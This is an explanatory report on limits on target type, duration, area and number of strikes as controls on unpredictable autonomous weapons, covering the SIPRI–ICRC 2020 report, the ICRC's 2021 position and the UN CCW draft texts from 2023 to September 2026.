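# Limits on target, time, area and scale as controls on unpredictable autonomous weapons

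## How an autonomous weapon picks its target and why its effects are uncertain

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. Its sensors pick up signals from the surroundings, software compares them with a stored description of a type of target, and the weapon strikes if they match. The principle is old, and a landmine that explodes under enough weight is one example. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) gives as perhaps the best-known example the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service in 1980 and is used against incoming missiles and aircraft. The person who activates such a weapon does not know in advance exactly what it will hit, where or when.

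Two institutions have proposed ways to make up for that gap in knowledge. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) is an independent institute that studies armed conflict and arms control. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a neutral humanitarian organisation that protects and assists victims of war and promotes international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how armed conflict is fought. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), written by researchers working with both, describes controls that could compensate for the uncertainty. A year later the ICRC (2021) asked states for binding limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of use, where scale means chiefly the number of strikes.

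Governments discuss these weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that restricts certain weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus. Informal talks began in 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has continued them since 2016. Stanciuc (2026) reported in November, in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, that the treaty's 128 members will keep talking until 2028, after Russia blocked formal negotiations.

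### From activation to strike

Article 36 is a British non-profit that presses for public scrutiny of weapons. In its paper *Target profiles* (2019), Richard Moyes describes every autonomous weapon as a chain of sensor, analysis and force that operates without human involvement for a set time and within a set area. For example, a loitering munition built to attack air-defence radars is an armed drone that circles over an area until it finds a radar and then dives into it.

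Before launch, engineers store a target profile in the drone. This is a description that a sensor signal must match to trigger a strike, in this case the radio signature of certain radar types. The commander chooses the search area and how long the drone may stay in the air. At this stage the commander knows the type of target, the limits of the search and whatever recent intelligence reveals about the people and buildings within those limits, but nobody on the launching side knows which radar, if any, will be transmitting.

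Once a person activates the weapon, it needs no further human action. Boulanin and colleagues argue that the attack legally begins at activation, rather than when the weapon later detects a target, because anything in the area that fits the target profile is already in danger.

The drone then searches for a target. Depending on the weapon, sensors measure heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or radio waves. The commander knows roughly where the drone is flying but, without a data link, not what has come within range of its sensors. When a signal fits the profile and any other programmed conditions are met, the software triggers the dive without anyone having looked at what produced the signal. Under human supervision, a person watches the weapon operate and can veto a strike or switch it off, so they may notice the match in time to stop it. Otherwise the commander finds out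 afterwards, if at all, what the drone hit and who was nearby.

An engagement is one application of force to one target. This drone carries out one engagement and is destroyed in it. A gun like the Phalanx can carry out many, so its user also does not know at the start how many there will be.

A weapon's effects depend heavily on how well its target profile fits the intended target. A typical anti-personnel mine goes off under a weight of more than 10 kilograms, and a typical anti-vehicle mine under more than 150 kilograms. The anti-personnel mine is meant for soldiers, but a child or a cow will also set it off. A profile can be much narrower. Article 36 gives the example of a system programmed with the acoustic signatures of individual enemy ships, which few other objects would match. However, a weapon with a narrow profile will miss real targets whose signals differ slightly from it. A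 broad profile also matches bystanders. For example, if a weapon strikes any warm vehicle engine, and nine of the ten vehicles on a road are civilian, a single shot will probably hit a civilian vehicle.

### Weapons whose user picks the target

A gunner who shells a bunker has chosen that particular bunker and aims at its coordinates, so the shell doesn't need to carry a description of a bunker. Article 36 describes this as applying force to a "where and when", whereas an autonomous weapon applies force to a "what". The strike can still go wrong because the intelligence was stale or the shell fell short, but a person chose the target, whereas nobody chose the individual radar that the drone dived into. The ICRC calls a weapon autonomous if no person chooses the specific target.

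That definition excludes much military automation, including missiles that lock on to a ship their operators have already chosen, drones that only fly themselves, and software that recommends targets but leaves the decision to staff officers. Most definitions depend on the word "select", which is still somewhat vague. As Sari points out, the person and the machine share the selection, because the person selects a category, such as enemy vehicles of a certain type, and the machine selects the individual vehicle.

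Armed forces have practical reasons to accept not knowing the individual target. According to the ICRC, proponents say that autonomous weapons react faster than people, hold an area without soldiers in it, keep working when the enemy jams the radio link, and can operate in larger numbers than human operators could steer. Some proponents also say the weapons are more precise, but the ICRC replies that they reduce precision because the user knows less about the eventual target. The two sides are partly using "precision" in different senses, since a weapon can accurately hit an object that matches its profile even if that object is a civilian bus that resembles a troop carrier.

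### Uncertainty from the surroundings and from the software

An autonomous weapon's software may follow a rule as simple as "if the signal is x, strike", which makes it easy to predict when the rule will apply. Boulanin and colleagues observe that the effects are still hard to predict because they depend on what is there when the strike comes. Since the launch, enemy troops may have left a house, making it a civilian building again, or civilians may have moved in next to a target that stood alone. The gap between activation and strike can range from minutes to months, and a longer gap or a wider area leaves more room for such changes. More encounters with varied objects also make it more likely that the target profile will match something its designers didn't anticipate.

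The enemy can also make an autonomous weapon's effects harder to predict. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a legal paper updated in March 2026, lists hacking, false signals and unforeseen interactions with other weapons as reasons why autonomous weapons are less reliable in war than in peacetime.

Designing a weapon with machine learning adds a different uncertainty. Engineers train the software on examples instead of writing the rule for recognising a tank, and the software arrives at a statistical pattern that people may be unable to read. This is the "black box" problem. Article 36 notes that the objects such software mistakes for targets may not look like targets to a human. Testers then have no good way to list what else fits the target profile, and a commander cannot know what to keep out of the area.

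Opaque software can still be fixed, so that the same input always yields the same output and long testing at least builds up a record. Software that keeps learning after activation is a bigger problem, because the weapon may no longer be using the target profile that the commander assessed at launch. Article 36 does not object to new profiles between uses, as long as someone has approved them and the commander understands them. Swarms, in which many drones react to one another, are also hard to predict. The ICRC argues that people can forecast a complex swarm's behaviour only in terms of probabilities, and doubts that a commander could limit its effects as the law requires.

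Uncertainty about the surroundings and uncertainty about the software make each other worse. UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute, links unpredictable outcomes to poor or biased data. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that AI weapons may misclassify targets in unfamiliar conditions, so a change in the surroundings can expose a weakness in the software. The two problems need different remedies, though. A shorter flight over a smaller area leaves less time and room for the surroundings to change, and probably exposes the software to fewer unusual inputs. But a commander learns nothing from a time limit about what the software reacts to, and the ICRC wants a ban on weapons that nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

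### The rules that every strike must satisfy

IHL binds people. Commanders and operators must judge whether an attack is lawful, and they answer for it. Four sets of rules matter here.

Distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives. They may attack only combatants, civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives, and they may not attack wounded or surrendering soldiers. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage at the time. Tanks, warships, missiles and military radars are military objectives by nature, but a hotel is one only while it houses troops. The ICRC gives two examples of how this affects target profiles. A merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon that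 responds to the sonar signature, shape and course of a type of enemy submarine. But a weapon meant for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over may well strike the same model of truck carrying a fleeing family.

The law also forbids indiscriminate weapons and, separately, indiscriminate attacks. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if, in its normal circumstances of use, nobody can direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as IHL requires. An example would be a weapon whose targeting software changes unforeseeably during use. An attack can be indiscriminate even if the weapon is not, as when a commander activates a weapon against troop carriers in a place where civilian vehicles can be expected to trigger it.

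Even when a target is lawful, proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Destroying a radar may be proportionate if it stands on a bare hill but disproportionate if it stands beside a crowded camp. No formula can compare civilian lives with military advantage, so a person has to weigh them, and the user of an autonomous weapon must do so without knowing which radar the weapon will strike.

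The rule on precautions in attack requires those who plan and carry out an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that minimise civilian harm, and to call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful. If a remotely piloted drone could do the same job as an autonomous weapon and let its operator abort when a school bus appears, the rule may require the commander to use the drone.

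According to the ICRC, users must make these judgements when they activate the weapon. They must assess every strike it might make across the whole area and period of its operation, allowing for changes they can reasonably foresee. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict constraints that reduce the number of outcomes. Sari disagrees about verification, arguing that the duty applies to the actual person or object under attack, so nobody can fully discharge it before the weapon has found one. On this reading, part of the verification has to happen after launch, and the proportionality assessment may have to wait too, because it presupposes a verified military target. This raises the question of how much of the work a machine may do, whereas the ICRC insists that people make the legal judgements. The law does not settle the matter, but both readings start from the difficulty that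 the user can verify very little at launch about an object the weapon has not yet found.

### How armed forces use these weapons today

Armed forces have handled this difficulty for decades, mostly by giving autonomous weapons narrow, well-defined tasks. Missile defence is the standard example. A missile closing on a warship leaves too little time for a person to identify it, decide and fire, so the crew switches the defence system to autonomous mode, and it fires on anything that matches the profile of an incoming missile. Active protection systems defend tanks against rockets and anti-tank missiles in the same way. These targets are military objectives by nature and have no people inside them.

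The ICRC reviewed such practice in 2021 and found that autonomous weapons generally strike military objects such as projectiles, aircraft, naval vessels, radars and tanks. Most run in autonomous mode only for short periods, and many sit in a fixed position. Most operate where there are no civilians, or where the user keeps civilians out with barriers, warning signs or exclusion zones. A human operator supervises almost all of them in real time and can step in. The ICRC gives no figures for "most" and "almost all", but Boulanin and colleagues describe much the same pattern. They add that the law is not the only motive, since armed forces worry about hitting their own side and commanders want weapons whose behaviour they can plan around. Accidents have still happened despite these limits.

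Mines are the main exception. Nobody can supervise a buried mine, so armies relied on fences, warning signs and marked no-go zones. These did not protect civilians well enough, and in 1997 a large majority of states agreed to ban anti-personnel mines. Apart from anti-personnel mines, the ICRC knew of no autonomous weapon in use against people in 2021. Robotic sentry guns at some borders and bases could already identify a person as a target, but as far as the ICRC knew, an operator still had to authorise each use of force.

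In its March 2026 paper, the ICRC still treats this careful practice as typical, but warns that the constraints on where and against what such weapons may be used are loosening. It points to the rapid spread of AI in targeting, the development of swarms, and "offensive" weapons such as loitering munitions, which widen the range of targets and situations. Sari also expects machine learning to extend autonomous targeting to less predictable surroundings. The ICRC noted in 2021 that many remote-controlled weapons can already identify and track targets by themselves, and that a software upgrade or a change of doctrine would be enough to let them fire without an operator.

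## What the 2020 SIPRI–ICRC report and the 2021 ICRC position propose

In June 2019, SIPRI and the ICRC gathered about thirty experts in Stockholm for two days to determine what human control over an autonomous weapon involves in practice. The experts worked through fictional but realistic missions on land, in the air, at sea and underwater. The exercises varied details such as whether civilians might be present, what the target profile described, how far the software relied on machine learning, and how long the weapon could loiter.

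Boulanin and colleagues drew on the workshop for their 2020 report and concluded that no single set of controls suits every situation. They do not give the outcome of each exercise, so this conclusion rests on expert judgement rather than field trials.

### The test of reasonable certainty

Boulanin and colleagues propose a test rather than a fixed recipe. Users must have reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects in the place where they use it, which requires understanding the weapon, the place, and how the two will interact. They must also exercise judgement and intent in each attack and have effective influence over what the weapon does. A commander who could forecast the effects very well but could not shape the operation would meet only the first requirement. The test does not define "reasonable" as a percentage, so two commanders could agree on the size of a risk and still disagree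 about whether it is acceptable.

Three groups of controls help users reach that certainty. Controls on the weapon's parameters restrict its targets, area, duration and effects, and include fail-safes that switch it off or destroy it if it leaves its limits or malfunctions. Controls on the environment keep civilians away, for example by closing a stretch of sea or airspace. Controls through human–machine interaction let a trained person watch the weapon and step in.

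Limits on target, duration, area and scale belong to the first group, and Boulanin and colleagues doubt that this group is enough alone. They allow an exception for a weapon that responds only to objects, such as warships or incoming missiles, that will stay military for as long as it operates. Its user may reasonably assume at activation that anything it responds to is a lawful target. The user of a weapon aimed at bridges cannot assume this, because a bridge is a military objective only in some circumstances. Most combat is too changeable for the exception to apply widely. The report therefore also calls for limits on the weapon's surroundings, and for human supervision in all but the most static and predictable settings.

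Supervision also has weaknesses, because people are poor at watching a machine that usually works and struggle to take over when it suddenly fails. In 2003 the American Patriot air-defence system hit friendly forces in two incidents in Iraq. The commander in charge described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Boulanin and colleagues also cite a staffing rule from Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, who studied how people work with robots. The rule requires one person per vehicle, one per payload, and a safety officer, so six drones with one payload each would need thirteen people. That removes much of the saving in personnel that makes autonomy attractive.

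The enemy can also jam the link between the weapon and its supervisor, who can then no longer veto a strike. Boulanin and colleagues say that users must plan for this by relying more on fail-safes and on restrictions such as the type of target, although they consider these controls insufficient alone. The controls can still work without a link. For example, a timer still runs out, and a drone with one warhead still has only one. An area limit is less reliable if it depends on satellite navigation, which an enemy can also disrupt.

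### Technical fixes or lasting legal limits

Workshop participants disagreed about how long such controls will be necessary. Some expected engineers to solve the problems eventually, so that a more sophisticated weapon could take on more tasks with less human control during an attack. Others held that IHL requires people to make judgements however good the technology becomes.

Boulanin and colleagues trace the dispute to three difficulties. The law requires value judgements that cannot be reduced to numbers, the relevant facts change after engineers have written the target profile, and the weapon's effects are hard to foresee. One camp thinks the limits come from today's technology and the other thinks they come from the law itself, but both accepted the three groups of controls as a minimum.

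Better sensors would help with some of this. A good enough camera might reliably tell an ambulance from a troop carrier. But no camera on the weapon can show whether a bridge is still worth destroying after the enemy column has taken another road. Headquarters could send the weapon that information, but then a person would be making the judgement during the attack, which is what the second camp wants. The second camp has the stronger argument for targets whose status depends on circumstances. For an incoming missile, the two camps would probably recommend much the same thing.

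### What each limit does

A limit on the type of target works mainly by restricting attacks to objects whose legal status is stable, such as warships, rather than objects whose status can change, such as lorries that soldiers have borrowed. A narrow target profile does not solve that problem, because even a perfect description of one pickup model also matches the pickups that farmers drive. Programmers can add a no-strike list of schools, hospitals or whole districts if someone has mapped them beforehand.

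A limit on duration leaves less time for soldiers to surrender, civilians to arrive or a building to change hands. It also helps the supervisor, whose attention fades over time. The user can enforce the limit by setting a timer before launch or switching the weapon off remotely. Boulanin and colleagues would put tighter limits on target profile and area, and stronger fail-safes, on any weapon that runs for a long time.

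A limit on area reduces the number of objects the sensors can encounter and makes it more realistic for the commander to find out what is there. The user can fix the weapon in place, program a boundary or steer the weapon by remote control. In 2021 the ICRC described limits on area, duration and scale as ways to give users enough awareness of the situation to anticipate an attack's effects.

The 2020 report addressed scale only under weapon effects, where Boulanin and colleagues expected the user to know the type and number of munitions the weapon could deliver. In 2021 the ICRC named scale as something to limit, alongside duration and area, and explained it as the scale or number of strikes. This goes further than the 2020 report, because a user can know that a weapon carries forty munitions without anyone having limited it to fewer.

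The ICRC cites the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions as a precedent for a numerical cap. The treaty bans weapons that scatter many small explosives, but it exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if, among other conditions, each submunition detects and engages a single target object and can destroy and deactivate itself electronically.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. An army sends an autonomous weapon to destroy enemy troop carriers in an area where civilians also drive. Some civilian vehicles will match the target profile by mistake, and the expected number of false matches is:

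**q × A × (d + r × T)**

Here q is the chance that a civilian vehicle matches the profile, A is the area in square kilometres, d is the number of civilian vehicles per square kilometre at the start, r is the number of new arrivals per square kilometre per hour, and T is the number of hours.

Suppose q is 0.02, d is 0.5 and r is 0.25. Over 100 square kilometres and four hours, the weapon would encounter 150 civilian vehicles, and on average three of them would match. The table shows what happens when the commander tightens the limits. Its last column assumes that vehicles turn up and match independently.

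| Setting | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100 km², 4 hours | 3 | 95% |
| 100 km², half an hour | 1.25 | 71% |
| 10 km², 4 hours | 0.3 | 26% |
| 10 km², half an hour | 0.125 | 12% |

Cutting the area to a tenth cuts the false matches to a tenth. Cutting the time to an eighth reduces them by much less, because the vehicles already on the roads at the start are still there. Even a very short operation over the full 100 square kilometres would produce about one false match, if the sensors could cover the whole area in that time. A narrower profile lowers q, which reduces the false matches in every row in proportion. Clearing all civilian vehicles from the area sets d and r to zero, so controls on the environment are very effective where they are possible.

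All of these figures depend on q, which engineers have to estimate from tests. If the true value were 0.2 instead of 0.02, the chance in the last row would rise from 12% to 71%. A cap of one engagement would still prevent the weapon from striking a second vehicle, however badly the engineers had misjudged q.

The cap does not make the first strike any more likely to hit a troop carrier. If the area holds as many matching civilian vehicles as troop carriers, the single strike has roughly an even chance of hitting a civilian vehicle. The formula also leaves out harm to people standing near a real troop carrier. Its assumption that false matches are independent is optimistic, since one common model of van could produce many at once.

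### The 2021 position

The ICRC had urged states since 2015 to agree on limits on autonomous weapons, but had left open whether these should be law, policy or shared good practice. On 12 May 2021 it called for legally binding rules. It argued that existing law does not answer every humanitarian, legal and ethical question about these weapons, and that new rules would bring certainty and stability.

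The 2021 ICRC position first recommended two bans. One covers unpredictable autonomous weapons, those "designed or used" so that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects. The word "used" matters because a weapon's effects may be predictable on the open sea but not in a port. The other ban covers autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against people.

The second ban goes further than the 2020 report did. Boulanin and colleagues had said that anti-personnel systems would probably always need closer human control, perhaps so close that a person would operate them remotely and they would no longer be autonomous. The ICRC objected in principle to reducing human life to sensor data. It also argued that a person's legal protection can change too quickly, and depends too much on context, for a target profile to capture it. Its later legal paper gives the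 example of a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender, whose movements may look to a sensor like those of a soldier preparing to fire. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since some states treat it as surrender and others only as a request to talk.

The ban on targeting people has an awkward boundary, because an autonomous weapon could still strike a tank with four soldiers inside but could not target a soldier walking beside it. The ICRC accepts that its ethical concerns extend to any autonomous weapon that endangers people, but says they are most acute when people are the direct target. The treaty banning anti-personnel mines similarly leaves anti-vehicle mines legal.

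For all other autonomous weapons, the position recommends a combination of limits on target type, duration, area and scale. It also recommends limits on the situations of use, such as allowing the weapons only where there are no civilians, and requirements for supervision and timely deactivation. It sets no maximum number of hours, square kilometres or strikes. This fits the 2020 report's warning that specifying human control in technical detail might be counterproductive, but it leaves much to each user's judgement.

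The ICRC later tightened its wording on targets. In 2021 it gave military objectives by nature as an example of a suitable limit ("such as"), but its later legal paper would allow only those targets. Its overall purpose did not change, and in August 2026 the ICRC (2026) repeated that it does not aim to ban all autonomous weapons.

Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* (2021) welcomed the combination of bans and regulations as a structure on which agreement was emerging. Some proponents of the weapons argue that machines may comply with the law better than people do. The ICRC replies that people are responsible in both cases, so the proper comparison is between people who choose a specific target and people who activate a weapon without choosing one. This correction is fair, but it does not prove the ICRC's further claim that autonomy always makes the commander's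 task harder. The ICRC argues from how the weapons function and does not compare their error rates with those of people, such as a frightened gunner who misidentifies a vehicle.

The legal paper adds a case for acting early, since the ICRC considers bans most successful when they come before a weapon reaches the battlefield, as with certain exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding lasers in 1995. This reasoning supports a ban on anti-personnel systems better than it supports limits on loitering munitions, which armed forces already use.

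### Judging every possible strike before activation

The ICRC (2025) set out the legal reasoning behind its proposals. Much of the argument depends on when an attack begins. Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, any violent act against the enemy counts as an attack, even a defensive one. This definition does not settle when the attack begins if a weapon may strike hours after launch.

The ICRC treats each time an autonomous weapon selects and strikes a target as a separate attack, and holds that each attack begins when someone activates the weapon. Like Boulanin and colleagues in 2020, it rejects the view that an attack begins only when the weapon detects or selects a target. Its main reason is that people must make the legal assessments, and after activation the weapon can strike without further human action. It also draws on the law of mines, under which several duties that normally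 apply to attacks arise when soldiers lay the mine. Boulanin and colleagues cite a 1982 survey of military-law specialists, whose general feeling was that an attack takes place whenever a mine directly endangers someone.

If the ICRC is right, a commander who activates a weapon with ten munitions may be starting ten attacks at once, and must be satisfied in advance that each would be lawful wherever and whenever it happened. The limits serve a legal purpose because they reduce what the commander must account for. In the invented example, this is about 150 civilian vehicles in the wide and long operation and about six in the tightest one. The ICRC's reading does not bind states, and they disagree about how much of it is already required by existing law.

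Proportionality makes the task harder, because the commander must forecast both civilian harm and military advantage. Expected civilian harm includes indirect effects, such as patients dying after a strike cuts off a hospital's electricity. The ICRC counts these effects however delayed or distant they are, as long as they are reasonably foreseeable. The military advantage of destroying the same type of radar may also change greatly from day to day.

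A long-running dispute over what counts as one attack affects the limit on scale. Several states, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom, assess military advantage across an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this for related strikes, such as loitering munitions sent against several radars to disable one air-defence system, but says unrelated strikes must be justified separately. Otherwise, a commander could release a weapon with many munitions and use the military gains from some strikes to excuse the civilian deaths from others. The ICRC considers an attack's effects especially difficult to forecast in cities, and calls for fewer strikes, shorter operations, smaller areas and the absence of civilians.

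The rules on precautions continue to apply after launch. Users must gather up-to-date information before the attack and, as far as feasible, during it. The ICRC concludes that a timer, a sophisticated fuse or a set of instructions written in advance does not by itself satisfy the law. Users also cannot excuse a missed precaution by saying that the weapon was too fast to stop or left no time to warn civilians. The rule that may oblige a commander to use a remotely piloted drone instead of an autonomous weapon can also, in some circumstances, require choosing an autonomous weapon that can be shut down quickly over one that cannot.

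"Feasible" means practically possible given the circumstances, including military and humanitarian considerations. An army facing heavy jamming could therefore argue that it cannot supervise its weapons. If a weapon does not allow its user to monitor and stop it, the ICRC would require a mechanism that destroys or neutralises it, and a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves the purpose for which it was launched.

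## How the limits entered the United Nations draft, 2023 to 2026

In May 2023 governments in the GGE concluded by consensus that states should, "where necessary", limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. The ICRC had asked for all four limits two years earlier. Article 36's *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* described this conclusion as the only significant content the group had agreed. The conclusion was not binding, and "where necessary" let each government decide whether it needed any limits.

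Stop Killer Robots objected in *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road* that this discretion arguably weakens what the law already requires. The objection has some force, because the ICRC holds that users must already limit their weapons in these ways to comply with IHL, and a text that treats the limits as optional could be read to mean that they need not.

The ICRC itself was less harsh. In *Autonomous weapons* (2023), a statement issued after the session, it called the limits important but said that states would have to spell them out before they could have any real effect. It regretted more that the group had left out a definition of autonomous weapons and a requirement that they be predictable, reliable, understandable, explainable and traceable. The chair, Flavio Damico of Brazil, had drafted both. Most delegations supported the requirement, and the definition had wide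 support, but the group reached consensus on neither. Without an agreed definition, the limits applied to weapons based on "emerging technologies" in this field, a phrase whose scope nobody had settled.

### The rolling text takes shape

In November 2023 the members of the CCW gave the GGE three years to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument", but did not decide whether that instrument would be a treaty. A new chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put forward a draft in 2024 and revised it from session to session. He called this rolling text a "best guess" in a briefing to other diplomats, published as Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, an archive kept by a disarmament group, lists versions of 26 November 2024 and 12 May 2025, with partial revisions between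 and after them.

The rolling text supplied a definition that the 2023 report lacked, and this definition determines which systems the limits cover. In November 2024 the text described an autonomous weapon as an "integrated combination" of weapons and technological components, and by December 2025 the wording had changed to "functionally integrated". *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, EJIL: Talk!, 2026) explains that under this wording, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery is not part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without the station.

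The definition and the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" were both still in dispute at the September 2025 session. At the end of that session, 42 states said in a joint statement that they were ready to start negotiating on the basis of the rolling text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that had taken this position, 66 of them CCW members.

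### What the December 2025 text asks of states

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, contains the limits in two places. One is paragraph III.7.B, which would have states ensure that the people responsible for a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, "including by limiting or otherwise restricting the scale of the operation". Scale here includes the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements the weapon can undertake autonomously.

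The 2023 report listed scale beside the other limits without explaining it. The December text makes scale the heading for all of them and lists the number of engagements as a separate item. This is clearer, because a cap of four engagements can be checked, whereas "scale" alone could have meant many things. The word "autonomously" leaves open whether the count starts again if a weapon has used its four engagements and an operator approves four more.

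Paragraph III.7.E overlaps with III.7.B. It would confine the weapon to "a defined perimeter" and restrict its use to "military objects" to make harm to civilians less likely. A perimeter is more concrete than a geographical scope, since it suggests a line the weapon must not cross. "Military objects" is less clear because the established legal term is "military objective". If the terms mean the same thing, the clause only repeats the rule of distinction, and a hotel that houses troops remains a permissible target. If "military objects" is narrower, the clause comes close to the ICRC's proposed limit to military objectives by nature. Taken literally, it would even rule out attacks on soldiers, since a soldier is not an object. The ICRC evidently did not rely on either of these narrower readings, as it kept asking for both rules to be stated explicitly.

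How firmly the draft would bind a state depends on a few words. Paragraphs III.1 to III.3 prohibit certain uses outright, and III.6 describes human judgement and control as "needed", but III.7 introduces its list of measures with "should", so a state that set no limit on duration would only be going against a recommendation. "Inter alia", which also introduces the list, only means that other measures may be added. "Including by" is more ambiguous, because it can mean either that limits are a necessary part of keeping effects under control or that they are one example of how to do so. A government with a very sophisticated weapon would presumably prefer the second meaning.

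The draft no longer qualifies the limits with "where necessary", although "context-appropriate" still allows some of the same discretion. A firmer rule, III.2, also supports the limits. It prohibits the use of any autonomous weapon whose effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". A commander who sends a weapon over a city for a week with no cap on strikes might breach that prohibition, whatever the status of the advice in III.7.

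The text contains no figures. A government could allow 30 days, 5,000 square kilometres and 200 engagements and still say that it had limited all three. The only check is whether the people responsible can adequately anticipate and control what happens, and the government itself judges whether they can. A single set of figures would be hard to defend for both a naval weapon on the open sea and a drone over a town, but the drafters could have required each state to set and record figures before each operation. Investigators could then at least compare those figures with the outcome.

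The table sets the December text against what the ICRC recommended in 2021.

| ICRC, 2021 | GGE on LAWS, December 2025 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ban weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain | III.2 bans use if people cannot anticipate and limit the effects as IHL requires | The draft bans the use, and designers need only take the ban into account |
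| Ban weapons designed or used to target people | III.3 bans attacks on civilians | The draft has no express ban on targeting soldiers |
| Limit types of target, for example to military objectives by nature | III.7.B covers types of targets and III.7.E "military objects" | "Should", and an unclear term |
| Limit duration, area and scale | III.7.B covers all three and III.7.E adds a perimeter | "Should" |
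| Limit the situations of use, for example to places without civilians | III.7.E aims to make civilian harm less likely | Civilians may be present |
| Require supervision and timely deactivation | III.7.D asks for timely deactivation "and/or" a self-destruct or similar mechanism | Nobody expressly has to watch the weapon |

The draft comes closest to the ICRC on duration, area and number of strikes. It is more specific than the ICRC's 2021 position in one respect, since III.7.C would stop a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during use. This protects the other limits, which the software could otherwise change.

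### Additions and deletions in 2026

UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a further rolling text of 5 June 2026 and a draft final report of 7 July. The June text kept the idea of functional integration in the definition. That summer the draft still had no ban on autonomous weapons that target people and no restriction to military objectives by nature, its two largest gaps. The ICRC recommended adding both in a paper for the last session, but considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty in 2027. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or in a stronger form, and specifically to keep the paragraph on the human role, now numbered 36.

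The session opened on 31 August, and a majority of countries supported the draft. The United States and Russia then proposed late changes and deletions, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*. On the last day, their diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document behind closed doors, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). Each of the two delegations had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number that many other countries had.

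The Post found that the two delegations had removed a requirement that the weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, a provision on ethical considerations, and a requirement that humans review military targets identified by AI before an attack. The words "predictable" and "reliable" do not appear in the December 2025 text, so delegations must have added them in 2026, within months of when they were removed. The group had also dropped predictability and reliability from Damico's draft in 2023.

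Human Rights Watch noted other removals, including references to explainability, traceability, and the design and development of autonomous weapons. Removing the references to design and development affects the limits directly, because a commander can restrict a weapon to a small area and a short time only if engineers have built it to stay within a boundary and stop on a timer. The December text had required states to take all its measures into account in design and development. The final report still includes legal reviews of new weapons, which give some attention to design.

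As relayed by IANS, neither the Post nor Human Rights Watch listed the limits on targets, duration, area and engagements among the deletions. In den Bosch later told CCW members that the report still specifies how people exercise control and judgement, with "relevant measures". The limits, or something close to them, therefore probably survived, but with fewer accompanying provisions to make a weapon's behaviour foreseeable.

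The group adopted its report on the night of 4 September. The chair had stopped the clock to let delegates finish, which is why AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) dated the agreement to Saturday, 5 September. Paragraph 25 replaced "functionally integrated" with components "operating together". In den Bosch said the meaning had not changed. Sari doubts this because a network of sensors and computers can operate together with a weapon even if nobody designed them as one system, so parts of such a network might now count as parts of an autonomous weapon.

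Another change to paragraph 25 could exempt some weapons from the limits altogether. According to the chair's explanation, recorded in a United Nations speech-recognition transcript of the last day, a weapon still meets the definition if people set a category of targets and the system picks what to strike within it. The paragraph treats a "specific group of targets" differently if the people planning the attack have identified the group themselves, for example a particular formation. So the definition covers a drone told to attack any tank in a valley, but apparently not drones sent against one column that scouts have already found, even if each drone chooses its own tank. Much will depend on how tightly armed forces define a "group", because a commander could call every vehicle on a front a formation.

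### Whether existing law is enough

The United States argues that IHL already governs how armed forces may use these weapons, and it prefers something closer to guidelines than to a treaty. Russia, India and Türkiye support this view. A senior diplomat told Le Poidevin that the American position had hardened over the previous six months, and other diplomats said that the United States had formally asked at least six countries for support.

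The week after the report's adoption, Russia told a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions or prohibitions. It expected autonomous weapons to bring advantages for compliance with IHL. Russia accepted that humans must control these weapons but wanted each state to choose the form of control, which would leave limits on duration, area and number of strikes entirely up to each state.

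The ICRC agrees that existing law applies in full, but objects that the law does not specify which autonomous weapons it rules out. The main prohibition of 2023, on weapons "incapable of being used in compliance" with IHL, illustrates the problem. Governments can all support it because it repeats existing law, even if they disagree about whether a particular loitering munition is legal. The ICRC also points out that states have always developed IHL in response to new weapons.

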